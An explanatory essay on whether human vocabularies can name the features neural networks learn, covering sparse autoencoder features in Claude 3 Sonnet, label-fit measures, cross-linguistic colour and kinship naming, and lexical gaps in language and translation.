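# Can a Fixed Human Vocabulary Name the Concepts a Neural Network Learned?

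## What would it mean for a word to name something a network has learned?

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between input and output. A neural network computes by passing long lists of numbers through layers of arithmetic. It learns its settings from examples rather than getting them from a programmer, so nobody decided in advance what any of the numbers should stand for. Researchers look for patterns in these numbers and describe them in ordinary words.

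In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) studied Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model (a network that reads and writes text) built by their employer, the AI company Anthropic. They found a pattern of internal activity that is strongest when a text refers to the Golden Gate Bridge. The same pattern appears when the model receives a picture of the bridge, or the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in any of several languages. The researchers catalogued the pattern as number 34M/31164353 and labelled it "Golden Gate Bridge". Unlike the number, the label is a claim about what the pattern represents, so it can be wrong.

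### Activations, features and labels

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every layer of the network produces a list of numbers, typically thousands long, called an activation. One can draw a list of two numbers as an arrow on paper, and a list of thousands is likewise an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. Many researchers work from the hypothesis that a network represents a concept as a direction in this space, and that an activation is roughly the sum of the directions of the concepts present. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, give a toy example with two numbers. If the arrow for "dogs" is [2.0, −0.3] and the arrow for "jump" is [0.6, 1.8], the activation for "dogs jump" is [2.6, 1.5].

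A feature is a reusable pattern in a network's activations, often a direction, that tracks some regularity in the network's inputs or outputs. Features are hard to find because we can observe only their sum. A network also seems to use many more directions than there are numbers in its activations, which is possible if the directions are nearly at right angles.

The tool that Templeton and colleagues used to pull the sum apart is a sparse autoencoder. It is a small extra network that learns a large set of directions and rewrites each activation as

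activation ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where each d is a learned direction, each f is a strength that is either zero or positive, and b is a fixed offset. Training pushes two ways at once: towards an accurate reconstruction, and towards small strengths, so that nearly all of the f's end up at zero. The largest of the three autoencoders that Templeton and colleagues trained had about 34 million directions, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the model's activations. Whatever remains belongs to no feature, and no label on a feature can describe it.

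After this procedure, a person or another language model labels each feature by reading the passages on which it is most active and writing down what they seem to have in common. A set of labels records less than the activation does. Simple addition ignores order, so "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would be identical, but McCoy and colleagues found that the networks they tested keep track of who does what. They edited a model's internal representation of a sentence about a clever doctor helping a lawyer so that "clever" described the lawyer instead. The model then behaved as if it had read the altered sentence, even though the labels "clever", "doctor" and "lawyer" are the same for both versions.

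Labeling a feature "Golden Gate Bridge" implies at least that when the feature is active, the text has to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues call this specificity, and they tested it by having another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about a thousand passages from 0 (irrelevant to the label) to 3 (a clean match). The strongest activations were essentially all on references to the bridge. Weaker ones included other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments elsewhere. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the median passage where the feature is active at all is rated irrelevant to the bridge on Anthropic's own scale. Templeton and colleagues answer that the largest activations have the most influence on what the model does, and that very weak ones probably mean little. Both points can be right. The label describes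 the top of the feature's range and would mislead a reader who took it to describe the whole range.

If a label is good, the feature should also be active whenever the concept is present. Templeton and colleagues had more trouble measuring this property, called sensitivity, because it requires a fair sample of texts about the concept. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) explains that the pressure to keep few features active can leave a "math" feature inactive on a passage about algebra, where a reader would expect it to be active, because a more specific "algebra" feature is active instead.

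The last question is what the feature does. When Templeton and colleagues set the bridge feature to ten times its highest natural value, Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. This is good evidence that the label fits the feature's effects as well as its causes, although the feature never reaches that strength on its own.

### Fixed vocabularies and free description

A vocabulary is fixed when someone chooses the names before examining the network. The names may come from a closed list of categories, the single words of a language, or a model's own tokens, and these sources differ considerably in what they leave out.

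The closed list is the narrowest. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) set out to label individual units in image-classifying networks, each of which responds to some visual pattern. They collected pictures in which annotators had marked objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, and merged the annotations so that every category corresponded to an English word. They then compared each unit with 1,197 of these categories and labelled it with the best match. One unit got the label "crosswalk" where a human annotator had written "horizontal lines". Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit that detects something familiar will score badly if that thing is not on the list.

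Mu and Andreas (2020) found an example of this in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, which used the same annotations but allowed combinations of categories joined by "and", "or" and "not". For one unit, the best short combination was "cradle or autobus or fire escape". These objects have little in common except that all three have vertical rails in the pictures, and the list had no entry for vertical rails.

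A language has far more single words than the annotators' list has entries. An ordinary English speaker could come close to the missing entry with "bars" or "railings". But a language's vocabulary is fixed too, in the sense that its speakers developed it for their own purposes, before there were any networks to describe.

A model's tokens are another kind of fixed vocabulary, since engineers choose them before training and the model can write nothing else. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study from Anthropic, introduces the Jacobian lens, a method that uses these tokens as names. For each token, the researchers compute the direction in the model's activations that, averaged over many contexts, makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later. They can then translate an activation into a ranked list of tokens. While one model was counting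 to five, the list included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The method names only concepts that fit in one token, and the researchers acknowledge that many important concepts take several.

A free description doesn't have to come from a list of names. Speakers can combine old words to describe something that nobody has described before, and can add exceptions and degrees. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with using a fixed vocabulary. It classes both tokens and the features of a sparse autoencoder as fixed vocabularies, because either method must express every activation as a weighted sum of items from a set list. In the paper's own method, one copy of a language model writes a short text about an activation, and a second copy tries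 to rebuild the activation from the text alone. The text can be about anything that English can express, but its details can be false, and a larger vocabulary would not fix that.

### When no name fits

When a researcher has isolated a feature but cannot find a good label for it, there may be no single word that fits, no short phrase that fits, or no fitting concept that people can grasp. Discussions of "alien" concepts in AI tend to conflate these very different situations.

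Another feature in Claude 3 Sonnet has no exact one-word name in English, but two words are enough to name it. It is active on a misspelled variable name in a Python program, and on the same mistake in two other programming languages, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It is also active on division by zero, on invalid input to a function and on programs that exit with an error code. The nearest English word is "bug", but someone who types a division by zero at a prompt has not written a bug. Templeton and colleagues call it a "code error" feature.

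Sometimes even a short phrase is not enough. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) mention the Korean word *jeong*, a kind of affection that develops only over time and can include hatred, and say that translating it as "affection" fails to do it justice. Kim says in a talk, *Alignment and Interpretability*, that explaining the word properly would mean telling the listener a lot about Korean culture. The listener can still learn the concept, but needs a long explanation, perhaps with examples.

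The remaining possibility is that no explanation, however long, would work. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) propose that language models may use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept, even where researchers can locate the corresponding pattern in the model, measure it and use it to change the model's behaviour.

The lack of a fitting word is not evidence that no concept fits, because a three-word phrase or a page of description might still express the concept. To show that people cannot grasp what a feature tracks, a researcher would have to rule out every longer description and every way of teaching it, and a collection of failed labels is far from enough to do that. A poor score against a closed list is even weaker evidence, because it may be that nobody thought to annotate the category, as with the vertical rails.

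### Two overlapping sets

The most common picture of how human and machine concepts relate comes from Been Kim's invited talk at a machine-learning conference in 2022. One circle, H, holds all the concepts that humans have, and another, M, holds all the concepts that machines have. The circles partly overlap, and the part of M outside H, written M − H, holds the concepts that only machines have. Kim's example from this region, according to AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022), was move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and which commentators found very strange. Kim wanted to enlarge the overlap between the circles.

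Hewitt and colleagues reproduce the diagram, but they expect that even where a concept seems to lie in the overlap, careful inspection will show that the human and machine versions differ. This warning matters more for labels than the diagram does. Their example is the "sentiment neuron", a single unit that researchers at OpenAI found in 2017, whose activity tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative in tone. Hewitt and colleagues think the name is not a bad label at first glance, but that it encourages people to assume the unit responds to sentiment as a person would, when it probably differs in systematic ways that nobody has yet worked out. This is part of their case for coining new words.

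The diagram sorts concepts rather than words, so a concept can be in the overlap even if English has no word for it. The region M − H includes both concepts that people have not learned yet and any that they never could. Hewitt and colleagues put whatever lay behind move 37 there because it is "yet to be understood", but someone could still come to understand it. Pierucci and colleagues draw the human-interpretable concepts as a small region wholly inside the model's larger space, since they are concerned only with what a model represents. Neither diagram can show a concept that is nearly shared. If the warning about the overlap is right, nearly shared concepts are the normal case, and the useful question about a label is how closely it fits.

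### Measuring the fit

We can measure how well a word fits a feature by counting passages in a large sample of text. The feature counts as active on a passage when its activation exceeds a chosen threshold. Suppose it is active on 100 passages, and readers judge a proposed one-word label to be true of 150. The feature is active on 60 of those 150.

We can treat the label as a prediction of where the feature will be active. Its precision is the share of its predictions that are correct, 60 out of 150, or 0.40. Its recall is the share of the feature's activity that it predicts, 60 out of 100, or 0.60. A vaguer label can raise recall but lower precision. Intersection over union combines the two measures by dividing the number of passages where the label applies and the feature is active by the number where at least one of these is true. Here that is 60 / (100 + 150 − 60) = 60 / 190, or 0.32.

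A longer phrase could replace the word, adding a case the word missed and excluding some it wrongly included. If the phrase is true of 110 passages, and 90 of these are among the feature's 100, the union shrinks to 120 and the score rises to 90 / 120 = 0.75.

| Description | True of | Shared with the feature | Precision | Recall | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 150 | 60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
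| Longer phrase | 110 | 90 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

The feature and the language are the same in both rows, so the low score in the top row shows only that single words describe the feature poorly.

Intersection over union leaves out the passages where the label is false and the feature is inactive, because counting them can make a poor label look accurate. In a sample of 10,000 passages, the one-word label and the feature would disagree on only 130, so one could truthfully report 98.7% agreement for a label that is wrong more often than right when it applies. The terms can also be confusing, because Templeton and colleagues define theirs from the feature's side. Their specificity is how often the label is true when the feature is active, which is recall in this example, and their sensitivity corresponds to precision.

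Published scores are much lower than these invented ones. Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector for a category if its score exceeded 0.04. They worked with individual pixels, which are harder to match closely than whole passages, so the figures are not directly comparable. Mu and Andreas's measurements show the same improvement, though. One of their units was labelled "bullring" from the closed list, with a score of 0.05. A combination of three categories raised the score to 0.12, and a combination of ten raised it to 0.17. By then it was clear that the unit responds to sports fields in general, except football fields. Across all the units they examined, the average score rose from 0.059 for single categories to 0.099 for combinations of up to ten.

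Longer descriptions can score well without explaining anything. A description that listed the feature's 100 passages one by one would score a perfect 1, and *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) cautions that lengthening a formula can artificially inflate the score. A comparison between vocabularies therefore has to hold length roughly constant or test each description on passages its author has not seen. A low score doesn't prove that the vocabulary is at fault either, since the search may have missed the right combination. In *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) built a search that is certain to find the best combination of categories up to a given length. They found that where categories overlap, 10–40% of the descriptions from the usual shortcut method were not the best available.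 Overlap scores also measure only when a unit is active. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) notes that Mu and Andreas's method leaves unclear how much the unit affects the network's output. To test for such an effect, Templeton and colleagues also intervened on the bridge feature.

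## How differently do human languages divide up the same world?

Researchers label features in a particular language, usually English. People everywhere have similar eyes, noses and families, so if their vocabularies still differ, a network with different inputs and a different task is unlikely to learn exactly the categories of English. But if unrelated languages share certain divisions, some ways of dividing the world are more likely than others.

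Semantic typology is the branch of linguistics that compares how languages sort meanings into words. Much of its evidence comes from colour, because a researcher can show the same physical samples to speakers of any language.

### Colour

Languages differ in how many colour terms they have. English has one main word for blue, while Italian has two, *azzurro* and *blu*, as *Comparing Distributions of Color Words* points out. Languages also differ in where they draw the borders between colours. According to *Does optimal partitioning of color space account for universal color categorization?*, Zuni, a language of New Mexico, has no term for orange, and its word for yellow covers those shades. In Berinmo, a language of Papua New Guinea, one category includes most of what English speakers call green and blue, and another includes the rest of green along with parts of yellow and orange. Berinmo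 therefore divides the shades that English speakers call green, but has no border where they separate green from blue.

In 1969 Brent Berlin and Paul Kay compared 20 languages and argued that this variation has limits. They looked only at basic colour terms, meaning single words that come readily to mind, apply to all sorts of objects (unlike "blonde") and do not name a shade of another colour. The number of these terms varied between languages, but the borders between them tended to fall in about the same places, and Berlin and Kay proposed an order in which languages acquire the terms. They counted eleven basic categories in all, which English speakers call white, black, red, yellow, green, blue, brown, grey, orange, purple and pink.

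Twenty languages were a small sample, and several of them were major languages of industrial societies. Berlin, Kay and Merrifield therefore ran the World Color Survey from 1976 to 1980. *Individual Biases, Cultural Evolution, and the Statistical Nature of Language Universals* describes the design. Interviewers worked with speakers of 110 unwritten languages in small, non-industrial societies, averaging 24 people per language. Each person saw 330 coloured chips one at a time, in a fixed random order, and gave a basic colour term for each. Ten of the chips ran from black through grey to white. The other 320 covered 40 hues at eight levels of lightness, each as saturated as possible. The interviewers also recorded which chip was the best example of each term.

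The answers supported both sides of the argument. Speakers of different languages grouped the same chips into different numbers of categories, with different borders. But *The Biological Basis of a Universal Constraint on Color Naming* reports that statistical analyses of the survey provided new evidence of universal constraints on how a language can divide colours.

Speakers of the same language can also differ in how they name things. In *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed*, researchers showed 23 coloured tiles to speakers of Hadzane, the language of the Hadza people of Tanzania. The average speaker named only about half of the tiles, and "don't know" was the most common response. A typical tile received about eight different names. Yet when a speaker gave several tiles the same name, those tiles all fell within one of the universal categories 74% of the time. The group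 as a whole had words for all of the categories, though no single speaker did. A language's colour vocabulary is partly an average over people who name things differently, and the same may be true of the English words that researchers use as labels.

### Naming as a trade-off

Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018) propose in *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle* that a vocabulary is a compromise between being simple and being informative. This could explain why the borders recur across languages even though the number of words varies. They model naming as a game between a speaker and a listener.

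The speaker sees a colour and forms a meaning, M. Because eyesight is imprecise, M is a spread of probability over neighbouring colours, centred on the one the speaker saw. The speaker then chooses a word, W. Many meanings can lead to the same word, so the word conveys less than the full meaning. The listener makes the best possible guess, which is the average of all the meanings that could have led to that word, weighted by how likely each one is. The guess is good if it puts high probability on Y, the colour the speaker was thinking of.

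Two quantities describe how a naming system performs. Its complexity, I(M;W), is the amount of information the word carries about the speaker's meaning, and it is high when the speaker has to make fine distinctions in choosing words. Its accuracy, I(W;Y), is the amount of information the word carries about the colour itself. The best naming system is the one that makes the following quantity as small as possible:

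F = I(M;W) − β · I(W;Y)

The number β sets how much accuracy matters relative to simplicity. When β is 1 or less, no system is better than one with a single word for everything. As β grows, larger vocabularies become worthwhile.

Suppose a speaker wants to pick out one of four equally likely objects. One bit is the information needed to settle a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely, so picking out one object takes two bits. Suppose first that the speaker can tell the objects apart perfectly. With two words that cover two objects each, complexity and accuracy are both one bit, and the listener has to guess between two objects. With four words, both quantities are two bits, and the listener is always right. F is 1 − β for two words and 2 − 2β for four, so four words are better, with a lower F, whenever β is above 1. With two words, F is the same whichever objects share a word.

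Now suppose the objects are two shades of red and two of blue, and each meaning assigns 75% probability to the shade the speaker saw and 25% to the other shade of the same colour. Even with a separate word for each shade, this uncertainty of 0.81 bits would remain.

| Naming system | Complexity | Accuracy, objects easy to tell apart | Accuracy, similar shades |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word for everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
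| Two words, one for the reds and one for the blues | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two words, each for one red and one blue | 1 | 1 | 0.19 |
| Four words | 2 | 2 | 1.19 |

Going from "red" and "blue" to four words adds one bit of complexity but only 0.19 bits of accuracy, so four words do better only if β is above about 5.3. The third row shows a bad vocabulary. Its two words have the same complexity as "red" and "blue", but they group shades that look nothing alike, so the listener learns very little from them.

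Each level of complexity has a highest possible accuracy, and these points form a curve. Zaslavsky and colleagues computed the curve for the 330 chips and found that the naming systems of the survey's 110 languages and American English were all close to it. The average shortfall was 0.18, where 0 would be optimal. It was 0.70 when they measured complexity by the number of common colour terms, as an earlier theory had done. Changing β alone produced optimal artificial vocabularies with different numbers of categories, and each resembled the natural language whose trade-off it matched.

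Zaslavsky and colleagues helped the model fit by choosing the best β for each language and by using naming data to estimate how often people need to talk about each colour. To guard against circularity, they tested each language with an estimate based on other languages. They also placed the colours in a coordinate system that approximates human vision, so the curve marks the best that speakers with human eyes could do. Creatures with different eyes would have a different curve, and even for the same eyes, a range of good vocabularies lies along the curve.

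### Kinship

Words for relatives vary at least as much as words for colours. Vietnamese speakers distinguish elder from younger siblings, and maternal from paternal grandparents. The linguist Alex François notes in *Universal constraints on lexicalisation*, a thread on the typology mailing list Lingtyp, that speakers of many languages use one word for a father and a father's brother, and usually a different one for a mother's brother.

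Kusaal, a language of Ghana, has three basic words for siblings, which David Eddyshaw lists in the comments on the Languagehat blog post *Languages and Concepts*. *Bier* is an elder sibling of the same sex as the speaker, *pitʋ* is a younger sibling of the same sex, and *taʋn* is a sibling of the opposite sex. None of them means "brother" or "sister", so to translate "my brother" into Kusaal, a translator has to know whether the speaker is a man or a woman and, if a man, which brother is older.

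In *On the Optimality of Kinship Naming*, Le, Lindeman and Alhama applied a version of the trade-off model to English, Dutch, Spanish and Vietnamese. They estimated how often people mention each relative by counting phrases such as "my mother" in large collections of text. With an ideal listener, all four systems were exactly on the optimal curve, but this follows from the model's assumption that people never confuse one relative with another. Every grouping was equally efficient in the version of the four-object example where the objects are easy to tell apart. For the same reason, a language with a single word for grandmothers and younger brothers would be on the curve too. Le and colleagues themselves derive that a system falls short only if the listener interprets the words badly. Their test therefore cannot show whether real kinship terms are better designed than random ones.

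In 2012, Charles Kemp and Terry Regier measured the complexity of a language's kinship terms by counting the logical rules needed to define them from building blocks such as "parent" and "female". Arbitrary groupings need more rules than natural ones, so real kinship systems would have scored badly if they were arbitrary. Kemp and Regier found that real systems are near the best available compromise between simplicity and informativeness.

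More recently, Kemp (2026), in *Symmetry in category systems across languages*, tested a simpler regularity. Siblings can be male or female and older or younger than the speaker, which gives four types. Kemp calls a set of terms symmetric if swapping male with female, or older with younger, leaves the division unchanged. English "brother" and "sister" are symmetric, and so would be four separate words. Except for a single word covering all four types, every symmetric division has an even number of categories. Among 1,172 sibling systems from around the world, those with three terms were less common than those with two or four, so Kusaal is one of the rarer cases. Kemp also found a strong preference for even numbers of terms for grandparents, grandchildren, cousins, nieces and nephews, and parents' siblings.

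The same idea predicts odd numbers of terms in other domains. Words for days usually balance around "today", so a symmetric system has one term for the present and equal numbers for the past and future. Kemp found that the most common of 157 such systems has five terms, reaching two days in either direction. Season names tend to come in even numbers, as predicted. For phases of the moon, the predicted preference for even numbers was too weak to be sure of, partly because some languages have two terms around the new moon and only one for the full moon. Symmetry is therefore only a tendency, and it doesn't predict which particular categories a language will have.

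### Smell, snow and rain

Some languages have many words for a subject that speakers of other languages describe mostly with phrases. In Marshallese, the language of the Marshall Islands, *jatbo* is the smell of damp clothing, *meļļā* is the smell of blood, and *aelel* is a fishy smell that lingers on the hands, the body or utensils. These examples come from *Do Inuit languages really have many words for snow?*, a popular account by Kemp, Vylomova and colleagues (2025) of their own research. Marshallese and several other Oceanic languages scored highest in that research for words related to smell. Scientific American's *Linguists Find Proof of Sweeping Language Pattern Once Deemed a ‘Hoax’* suggests that humid air may make scents stronger in the region, but the researchers do not know why these languages scored so high.

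In *A computational analysis of lexical elaboration across languages* (2025), Temuulen Khishigsuren, Kemp and two colleagues studied lexical elaboration, which means having many words related to one concept. The best-known claim about lexical elaboration, concerning Inuit words for snow, has a poor reputation because writers inflated it for decades. The team collected 1,574 bilingual dictionaries that translate between English and 616 other languages. For each concept, they measured the share of a dictionary's text taken up by the English word for it. They then checked 163 claims from earlier literature against the dictionaries and confirmed 147 of them, or 90%.

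Eastern Canadian Inuktitut had the highest score for "snow", and the other two Inuit languages in the collection also scored high. The top twenty included Japanese and Scots. All the top languages for snow come from snowy regions, as one would expect if people develop words for what surrounds them. Rea, writing for Carnegie Mellon University, reports that an earlier study similarly found that languages with one word for both snow and ice tend to come from warmer places.

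Vocabulary for rain did not follow the climate so closely. Some of the highest scores belonged to southern African languages, including Nyanja, Shona and East Taa, although rainfall there is moderate. East Taa has a respectful way to address thunder for bringing rain, and a word for a ritual meant to bring rain. Kemp and colleagues think this is because people depend on rain and so talk about it even when there is none. If so, vocabulary would depend on what speakers need to discuss, which is only partly determined by what they see around them. Their data on dancing suggest that culture matters too, with high scores among languages of North America, Africa and Australia.

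*Usage frequency predicts lexicalization across languages*, by Khishigsuren, Mollica and colleagues, supports this explanation. Across more than a thousand concepts, they found that the more often people talk about a concept, the more likely languages are to have a word for it. A short word saves effort only if people use it often. The linguist Lynne Murphy makes the same point about *jatbo* in Scientific American, arguing that English speakers can say "smell of damp clothing" and would probably shorten it if the subject came up every day.

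Critics doubt that dictionary counts measure vocabulary. On Languagehat, Eddyshaw objects that this method would treat Kusaal's unrelated words for millet beer, millet porridge and grinding millet as words for millet. Inuit languages raise another problem, because their speakers can build a single word for what takes a phrase in English. Language Log's *Linguistic relativity* recounts the anthropologist Franz Boas's observation that these languages have about as many roots for snow as English does, but more ways of extending each root into a single word. Murphy adds that dictionaries capture a language at one time and from one perspective. Some of those in the collection are centuries old and may reflect what missionaries or traders wanted to know.

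The researchers concede much of this. Because of copyright, they could see only how often each word occurred, so they could not separate definitions from example sentences. In the Grammar Girl podcast episode *How can there be hundreds of words for snow?*, Kemp blames this limitation for most of the 16 claims that the data did not confirm. The claim that Hindi has many terms for doctors may have failed, for example, because "doctor" is so common in example sentences. Using shares instead of raw counts keeps large dictionaries from automatically scoring highest. Kemp expects that dictionaries into French would have given nearly the same results for snow and rain, though results for emotions and values might differ. Khishigsuren adds that lexical elaboration alone cannot tell us about a culture.

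These replies work better for the geographical comparisons than for the number of words. The confirmed claims show that dictionaries of some languages give unusual space to certain subjects. This is good evidence of what speakers and dictionary-makers found worth recording, but it doesn't show how many separate categories the speakers use. Kemp also acknowledges that the team could study only concepts for which English has a single word, a limitation that more dictionaries would not remove. The closed list that Bau and colleagues used for image networks had the same limitation.

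### When neural networks do the naming

People have similar bodies and ways of life, so it is hard to tell which of these produces the patterns their languages share. Researchers can vary the conditions by studying neural networks that invent their own words. In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of networks to play a colour-discrimination game. The networks' vocabularies balanced accuracy against complexity much as human languages do. This balance depended crucially on the networks having to send discrete symbols. The researchers conclude that efficient colour naming may be a general property of communication with discrete symbols and may not require human biology.

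Human colour naming may be shaped by how languages are passed on as well as by communication. In *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023) had neural networks communicate with each other and learn their vocabularies from the previous generation. The resulting colour names were efficient and similar to human ones. Communication alone and learning across generations alone each produced this result less clearly.

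Networks can also drift away from human categories while still communicating successfully. In *Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context*, Zhang, Ürker and colleagues (2026) had a speaker network and a listener network play a game in which the listener picks out the colour the speaker names. The networks first learned English colour names that people had used in a similar game, then practised together with success as the only goal. They became better at picking out the right colour, but the range of colours each word covered changed. Human colour categories tend to be convex, which means that if two shades are both green, the shades between them are green too. The networks' categories, including "green", often had gaps and odd extensions. When the speaker played with up to 30 listeners in turn, its categories became more convex. Zhang and colleagues suggest that private conventions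 are harder to maintain with many partners.

This experiment matters for labels because the word stayed the same while its meaning changed. Features inside a language model form under conditions even less like those of human speech. Only later layers of the same network receive the features, and those layers train together with the ones that produce them. The network can also activate many features at once instead of choosing one word at a time. If vocabularies fit the needs and constraints of their users, we could expect a system with these constraints, and with the task of predicting text, to draw some of its distinctions differently from human languages.

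It is harder to say how far a network's categories would depart from ours. The colour experiments suggest that there are limits, since networks that had to communicate under similar constraints arrived at similar solutions. Language models also learn from text that people wrote using human categories. But the networks in Zhang and colleagues' study received colours in coordinates that approximate human vision, so part of the resemblance was built into their input. Whether separately trained networks tend to converge on the same concepts is another question.

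Even a pattern that holds in every language may be a poor guide to what a network can represent. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik, 2026) discusses a proposed universal about simple words such as "all", "some" and "few". If many people in Amsterdam ride a heavy bike to work, then many ride a bike to work. With "few" the inference is reversed: if few ride a bike to work, then few ride a heavy bike to work. According to the proposal, every simple word of this type supports inferences in one direction or combines meanings that do. "An even number of" supports neither direction, since one more cyclist can make the sentence true or false, so no language should have a simple word for it. Yet children learn what an even number is, and a computer can check for one in a single step.

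## What is a lexical gap, and does a missing word stop people conveying the idea?

In linguistics, a lexical gap is a concept that a language has no word for, though another language may have one. English, for example, has no word for the smell of damp clothing. The number of gaps in a language depends on what counts as a word.

### One word or a set phrase?

Under the strict definition, a language has a lexical gap when it has no single word for a concept. Jung, Cohen and Bergen (2026), in *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs*, prefer this definition because it spares them from deciding which phrases are conventional. Khishigsuren, Bella and colleagues (2022), in *Using Linguistic Typology to Enrich Multilingual Lexicons*, say there is also no gap if speakers use a fixed combination as a unit, such as "elder brother". They don't accept a phrase that a speaker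 puts together for the occasion, such as "father's elder brother".

The concept of an elder brother is therefore a gap in English on the strict definition but not on the broader one. Khalilia, Bella and colleagues (2023) mark it as a gap in *Lexical diversity in kinship across languages and dialects*, although several of them also worked on the 2022 study. In their table of sibling words, no meaning has a word in both English and Japanese. English has "sibling", "brother" and "sister", but no single word that also gives relative age. Japanese has separate words for elder brother, younger brother, elder sister and younger sister, but none for a brother, sister or sibling of any age.

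The strict definition is easier to apply, since even native speakers can disagree about whether "paternal uncle" is a set phrase. But it would count some concepts as gaps even though people express them without trouble, such as "code error", the two-word label that fitted a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. Khishigsuren and colleagues also require a word to be in general use, so they reject "nibling", meaning a nephew or niece, which only specialists know.

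### Counting the gaps in kinship

Dictionaries list the words a language has but rarely the ones it lacks, so researchers usually have to infer gaps. Khishigsuren and colleagues did this for kinship terms, which vary greatly between languages. They combined attributes such as the relative's gender and age and the speaker's gender, and kept the combinations that at least one language is known to have a word for. They arranged the resulting 198 concepts in a hierarchy. "Father's elder brother", for example, comes under "paternal uncle", which comes under "uncle".

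Their largest source was a 1970 survey by the anthropologist George Murdock, which covers 566 languages. It classifies each language by the distinctions its speakers make, without giving the words. Javanese, for instance, belongs to a group of languages with terms for an elder brother, an elder sister and a younger sibling, so "younger brother" must be a gap.

The team also collected kinship words in 166 languages from the online dictionary Wiktionary and used two rules to identify gaps. Under the first, a concept is a gap if neither it nor the broader concept directly above it has a word. English has "uncle", so this rule leaves "paternal uncle" undecided, in case speakers use it as a set phrase. "Father's elder brother" is a gap because English has no single word for it or for "paternal uncle". Under the second rule, concepts that depend on the speaker's gender or age are gaps in any language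 whose kinship terms are known not to vary with either.

For each of ten languages, two speakers then checked the results or supplied the data. Of the gaps inferred from Wiktionary, 99.7% were correct. The rare mistakes came from words missing from Wiktionary, such as the Hungarian word for grandparent. The rules also found 85% of the gaps that the speakers identified.

The finished resource contains 1,911 words and 37,370 gaps in 699 languages. These totals don't show how common gaps are relative to words, because the words come from only 168 languages and about 70% of the gaps come from Murdock's survey, which contains no words. The team assumed the survey was reliable and mainly checked the Wiktionary data. The survey may be incomplete, since Khalilia and colleagues list a general Javanese word for sibling, *sedulur*, that is missing from Murdock's pattern.

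English has 32 words or set phrases for the concepts studied, and 154 gaps. Few English speakers would notice most of these gaps. Every concept without a word can still be described in English, because the researchers gave their speakers the whole list in English, including entries such as "elder sister's child (as pronounced by a female speaker)".

### Gaps and language models

Lexical gaps do cause trouble for translation software. In December 2021, Khishigsuren and colleagues gave Google Translate the sentence "My brother is three years younger than me". Its Hungarian, Japanese, Korean and Mongolian translations all meant that the speaker's elder brother was three years younger. The system had chosen a word that added false information. A human translator would have seen from the rest of the sentence that the brother was younger. The Russian translation was correct, because Russian has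 a general word for brother. In 2024, the system made the opposite mistake and lost information when translating a Chinese sentence about an older male and an older female cousin. *Translation-based Lexicalization Generation and Lexical Gap Detection* (Li, Hauer and colleagues, 2024) reports the result as "I have a cousin, but I have no cousin".

The kinship method needs an agreed hierarchy of concepts, and emotions do not have one. Psychologists disagree, for example, about whether being devastated is a kind of sadness. Jung and colleagues therefore used the activations of language models trained on Korean and English to look for gaps. They started with a hand-checked list of emotion adjectives, in which 19 Korean words had no one-word English translation and 27 English words had none in Korean. They put each adjective into the sentence "I am X", or its Korean equivalent, and recorded the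 model's activation for it. Then they measured how similar this activation was to that of the closest word in the other language. The similarity should be high for a word with a true equivalent and lower for a gap word.

They ran 4,000 versions of the test in each direction, varying the model, the layer, the mathematical treatment of the activations and the sample of words. Gap words tended to have weaker matches than ordinary words in 94% of the versions for Korean and 97% for English. The researchers then trained a classifier on these similarities. Given one gap word and one ordinary word, it rated the gap word as more likely to be a gap about 81% of the time for Korean and 76% for English. At the recommended cut-off, it flagged 18 of the 19 Korean gap words and 26 of the 27 English ones, along with some ordinary words. Bilingual speakers would still have to check the flagged words, but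 they would have a much shorter list. One of the two missed gap words was "lovesick", perhaps because the models handle compound words badly.

The test covers one language pair and few gap words, and the researchers kept only the models and layers that best separated true translations from false ones. Within those limits, it suggests that a model represents a Korean emotion differently from the nearest English word. Using that English word to label the representation would give a worse fit than usual, and the low similarity would be a sign of this.

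Jung and colleagues summarise studies of whether lexical gaps make models perform worse, though they did not test this themselves. Ebrahimi and von der Wense (2024) found that models did worse on questions involving lexical gaps with machine translations than with correct ones, and that the loss grew with the distance between the languages. Lee and colleagues (2025) found that models trained mainly on English struggled to respond appropriately to situations involving Korean emotion words with no English equivalent. The missing words may be only part of the reason, since a model trained on little Korean text also learns less about Korean life.

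### A word that no language has

Some gaps are accidental. Polish has a word for the day after tomorrow, *pojutrze*, and English doesn't, though nothing about English prevents it from having one. Other gaps are systematic, meaning that something rules the word out. According to Li and colleagues, Noam Chomsky and Morris Halle first drew this distinction for sounds. "Blick" is not an English word but could become one, whereas "bnick" breaks the rules of English pronunciation.

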